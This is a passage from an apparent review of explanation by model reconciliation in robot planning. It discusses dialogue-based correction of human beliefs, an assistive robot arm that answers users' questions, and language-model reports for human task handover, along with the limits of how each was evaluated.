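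The belief about the gripper is harder to correct. The person objects that the robot can't put the block down because it is no longer holding it. The robot's model has the same precondition, so the robot looks for an earlier action that puts the block in its hand and explains that picking up the block does so, which the person already knows. As published, the procedure then runs out of proposals and the dialogue ends without agreement, because after this kind of objection it never considers that the person may believe an action has an effect it doesn't have. The fix would probably be small, since the procedure does consider such false effects when the person offers a shorter plan.

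The experiments couldn't have exposed this problem, because none of Ho and Tran's altered copies contained an effect that doesn't exist.

A second program, with a complete planning model and its own planner, played the human. The dialogues took one to seven rounds, and the explanations matched those from earlier programs that had access to the human model, so the robot didn't need the model in advance for these alterations. Planning took most of the running time, including all but four of the 4,124 seconds in the slowest dialogue.

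A real person would find the simulated human's role demanding. In each round they would have to check whether the plan is valid, look for a shorter one, and state in the robot's terms exactly which condition fails. They would also have to absorb a lot of information at once, as in the Rover problem, where the robot conveyed 41 items in three rounds.

People's ratings of a robot's steps can also replace a supplied model, as in the warehouse study by Sreedharan and colleagues. This works only if new users resemble the participants and someone has already written the messages.

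### An assistive robot that answers questions

Besch and colleagues built a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair, designed for people with severe motor impairments. It has no explicit model of the user. It infers a likely misunderstanding from a question such as why the arm can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model picks out the action and the object, and compares them with the robot's records in this order:

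1. **Known objects.** If the object isn't in the database, the robot replies that it doesn't know it.
2. **Available actions.** If the action is possible after all, the robot replies that it is.
3. **Detected objects.** If the robot knows the object but hasn't detected one nearby, it replies that it can't see it.
4. **Blocked actions.** If a precondition is missing, the robot names it. If the action is neither available nor blocked, the robot replies that it hasn't learned how to do it.

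Someone who asks why the arm can't cut an apple presumably thinks the arm knows how to cut. In effect, the system builds a one-item human model when it needs one.

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot can't use a microwave because it has recorded the door as closed, the user can reply that the door is open, and the system changes the record. If the robot has missed an object, a vision-language model checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, the system adds the object based on the user's statement alone. The system therefore drops standard model reconciliation's assumption that the robot's model is correct.

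The researchers first tried the system themselves on the real robot. They then tested parts of it on 40 prepared episodes, each with an image, the robot's records, a user's query and an expected reply. They ran each episode three times.

| Task | Episodes | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot hasn't detected an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain a missing precondition | 11 | 78.8% |
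| Suggest how to find a missing object | 16 | 78.1% |

A model given the image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks. Many of the precondition errors came from names in the records. The robot's name for a kitchen cabinet was "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes misinterpreted this as an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy on preconditions from 78.8% to 92.4%.

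One of the researchers and a language model judged the replies and agreed closely, but the same model had also generated the replies. The scores measure how well the system reports what is in the robot's records, not whether it correctly identifies what a puzzled user believes. Besch and colleagues leave a user study to future work.

The system also has a narrower scope than model reconciliation. It can explain why the robot can't do something, but not why Fetch tucks its arm when a shorter plan seems available. Explaining that would require comparing the robot's plan with the one the person expects, which Besch and colleagues also leave for future work. They can do without a human model partly because they don't yet explain why a plan is optimal.

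### Reconciling reports instead of beliefs

Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, argue that sometimes nobody could supply a human model, even in principle. When a worker hands over an unfinished task, the successor may not have been chosen yet, and the report has to be ready before anyone can ask what the successor knows. The system therefore reconciles two descriptions of the task, the computer's event log and the outgoing worker's notes.

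It converts both into facts, such as which patient needs which medicine, and records which source supports each one. It then flags contradictions and removes facts that later events have made outdated. A language model writes the report from the remaining facts.

Thirteen students played a game in which they fetched items and carried messages for five patients in a building laid out like a hospital ward. After ten minutes they stopped and wrote notes for a successor. The log recorded their movements and deliveries but not their conversations, so neither the notes nor the log was complete. The researchers scored each report by how much searching it would save a successor and how much harm its false statements would do, measuring both in units based on the game.

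The students' own notes saved a median of 159 units of searching, while the system's reports saved 549. The median penalty for false statements was 136 for the notes and 46 for the reports. Giving the log and the notes directly to the same language model saved a similar amount of searching, but the penalty rose to 180.

Using the log alone saved less searching, but its median penalty for false statements was zero. It also did better than the log and notes together on the paper's combined score, which gives false statements triple weight (275 against 370, where lower is better). The notes supplied facts that the log couldn't record, but also mistakes that the system couldn't check.

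The full system's advantage over a direct request in the main tests, which used GPT-4.1-mini, disappeared with the stronger GPT-5.6-terra. Giving the stronger model both sources directly produced a combined score of 203, compared with 233 for the full system. The careful reconciliation seems to have made up for a weakness of the smaller model.

No successor read any of the reports, so the savings are estimates. They also rest on a small human model, because the scoring assumes a successor who knows which rooms to search for patients and supplies but nothing about the current state of the task. A successor who had just worked in the same ward would gain less from the report, and one who didn't know the building might need something else. More than a third of the students' notes was general advice, such as dealing with one patient at a time. The system left this advice out and the scoring gave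 no credit for it, though a newcomer might have found it useful.

### What the designer still has to supply

| Approach | The designer supplies | People supply |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated model | A list of possible errors that includes the real ones | Truthful answers, if the robot asks questions |
| Abstraction | The facts that the person ignores | Nothing |
| Dialogue (Ho and Tran) | A vocabulary that both sides share | Truthful and exact objections, or a better plan |
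| Learned reactions (Sreedharan and colleagues, 2019) | A set of messages, and earlier users who resemble the new ones | Ratings of the robot's steps |
| Assistive robot (Besch and colleagues) | Records of objects and actions, with readable names | A question, and corrections if the robot is wrong |
| Task handover (Bishop and colleagues) | An event log, and rules for which facts replace others | The outgoing worker's notes |

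Some of these inputs are easier to check than others. A designer can find a misleading name such as "ikea_bagganas" by reading the system's failed replies, and can compare an event log with what happened. A list of possible errors is harder to check because it is a claim about people. The tests of annotated models couldn't have revealed a bad list, because the true model was always on it.

Truthfulness is also a demanding requirement. Even people with no reason to lie about a blocked path can misread a question, or say they agree because they are tired of the conversation. Ho and Tran's program never does either, so success with it doesn't show how well the method would work with people who do.

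Researchers could test some of this without recruiting participants. They could give the simulated person an error that isn't on the designer's list and count how often a conformant explanation still works. They could test the dialogue the same way by making some of the simulated answers wrong.
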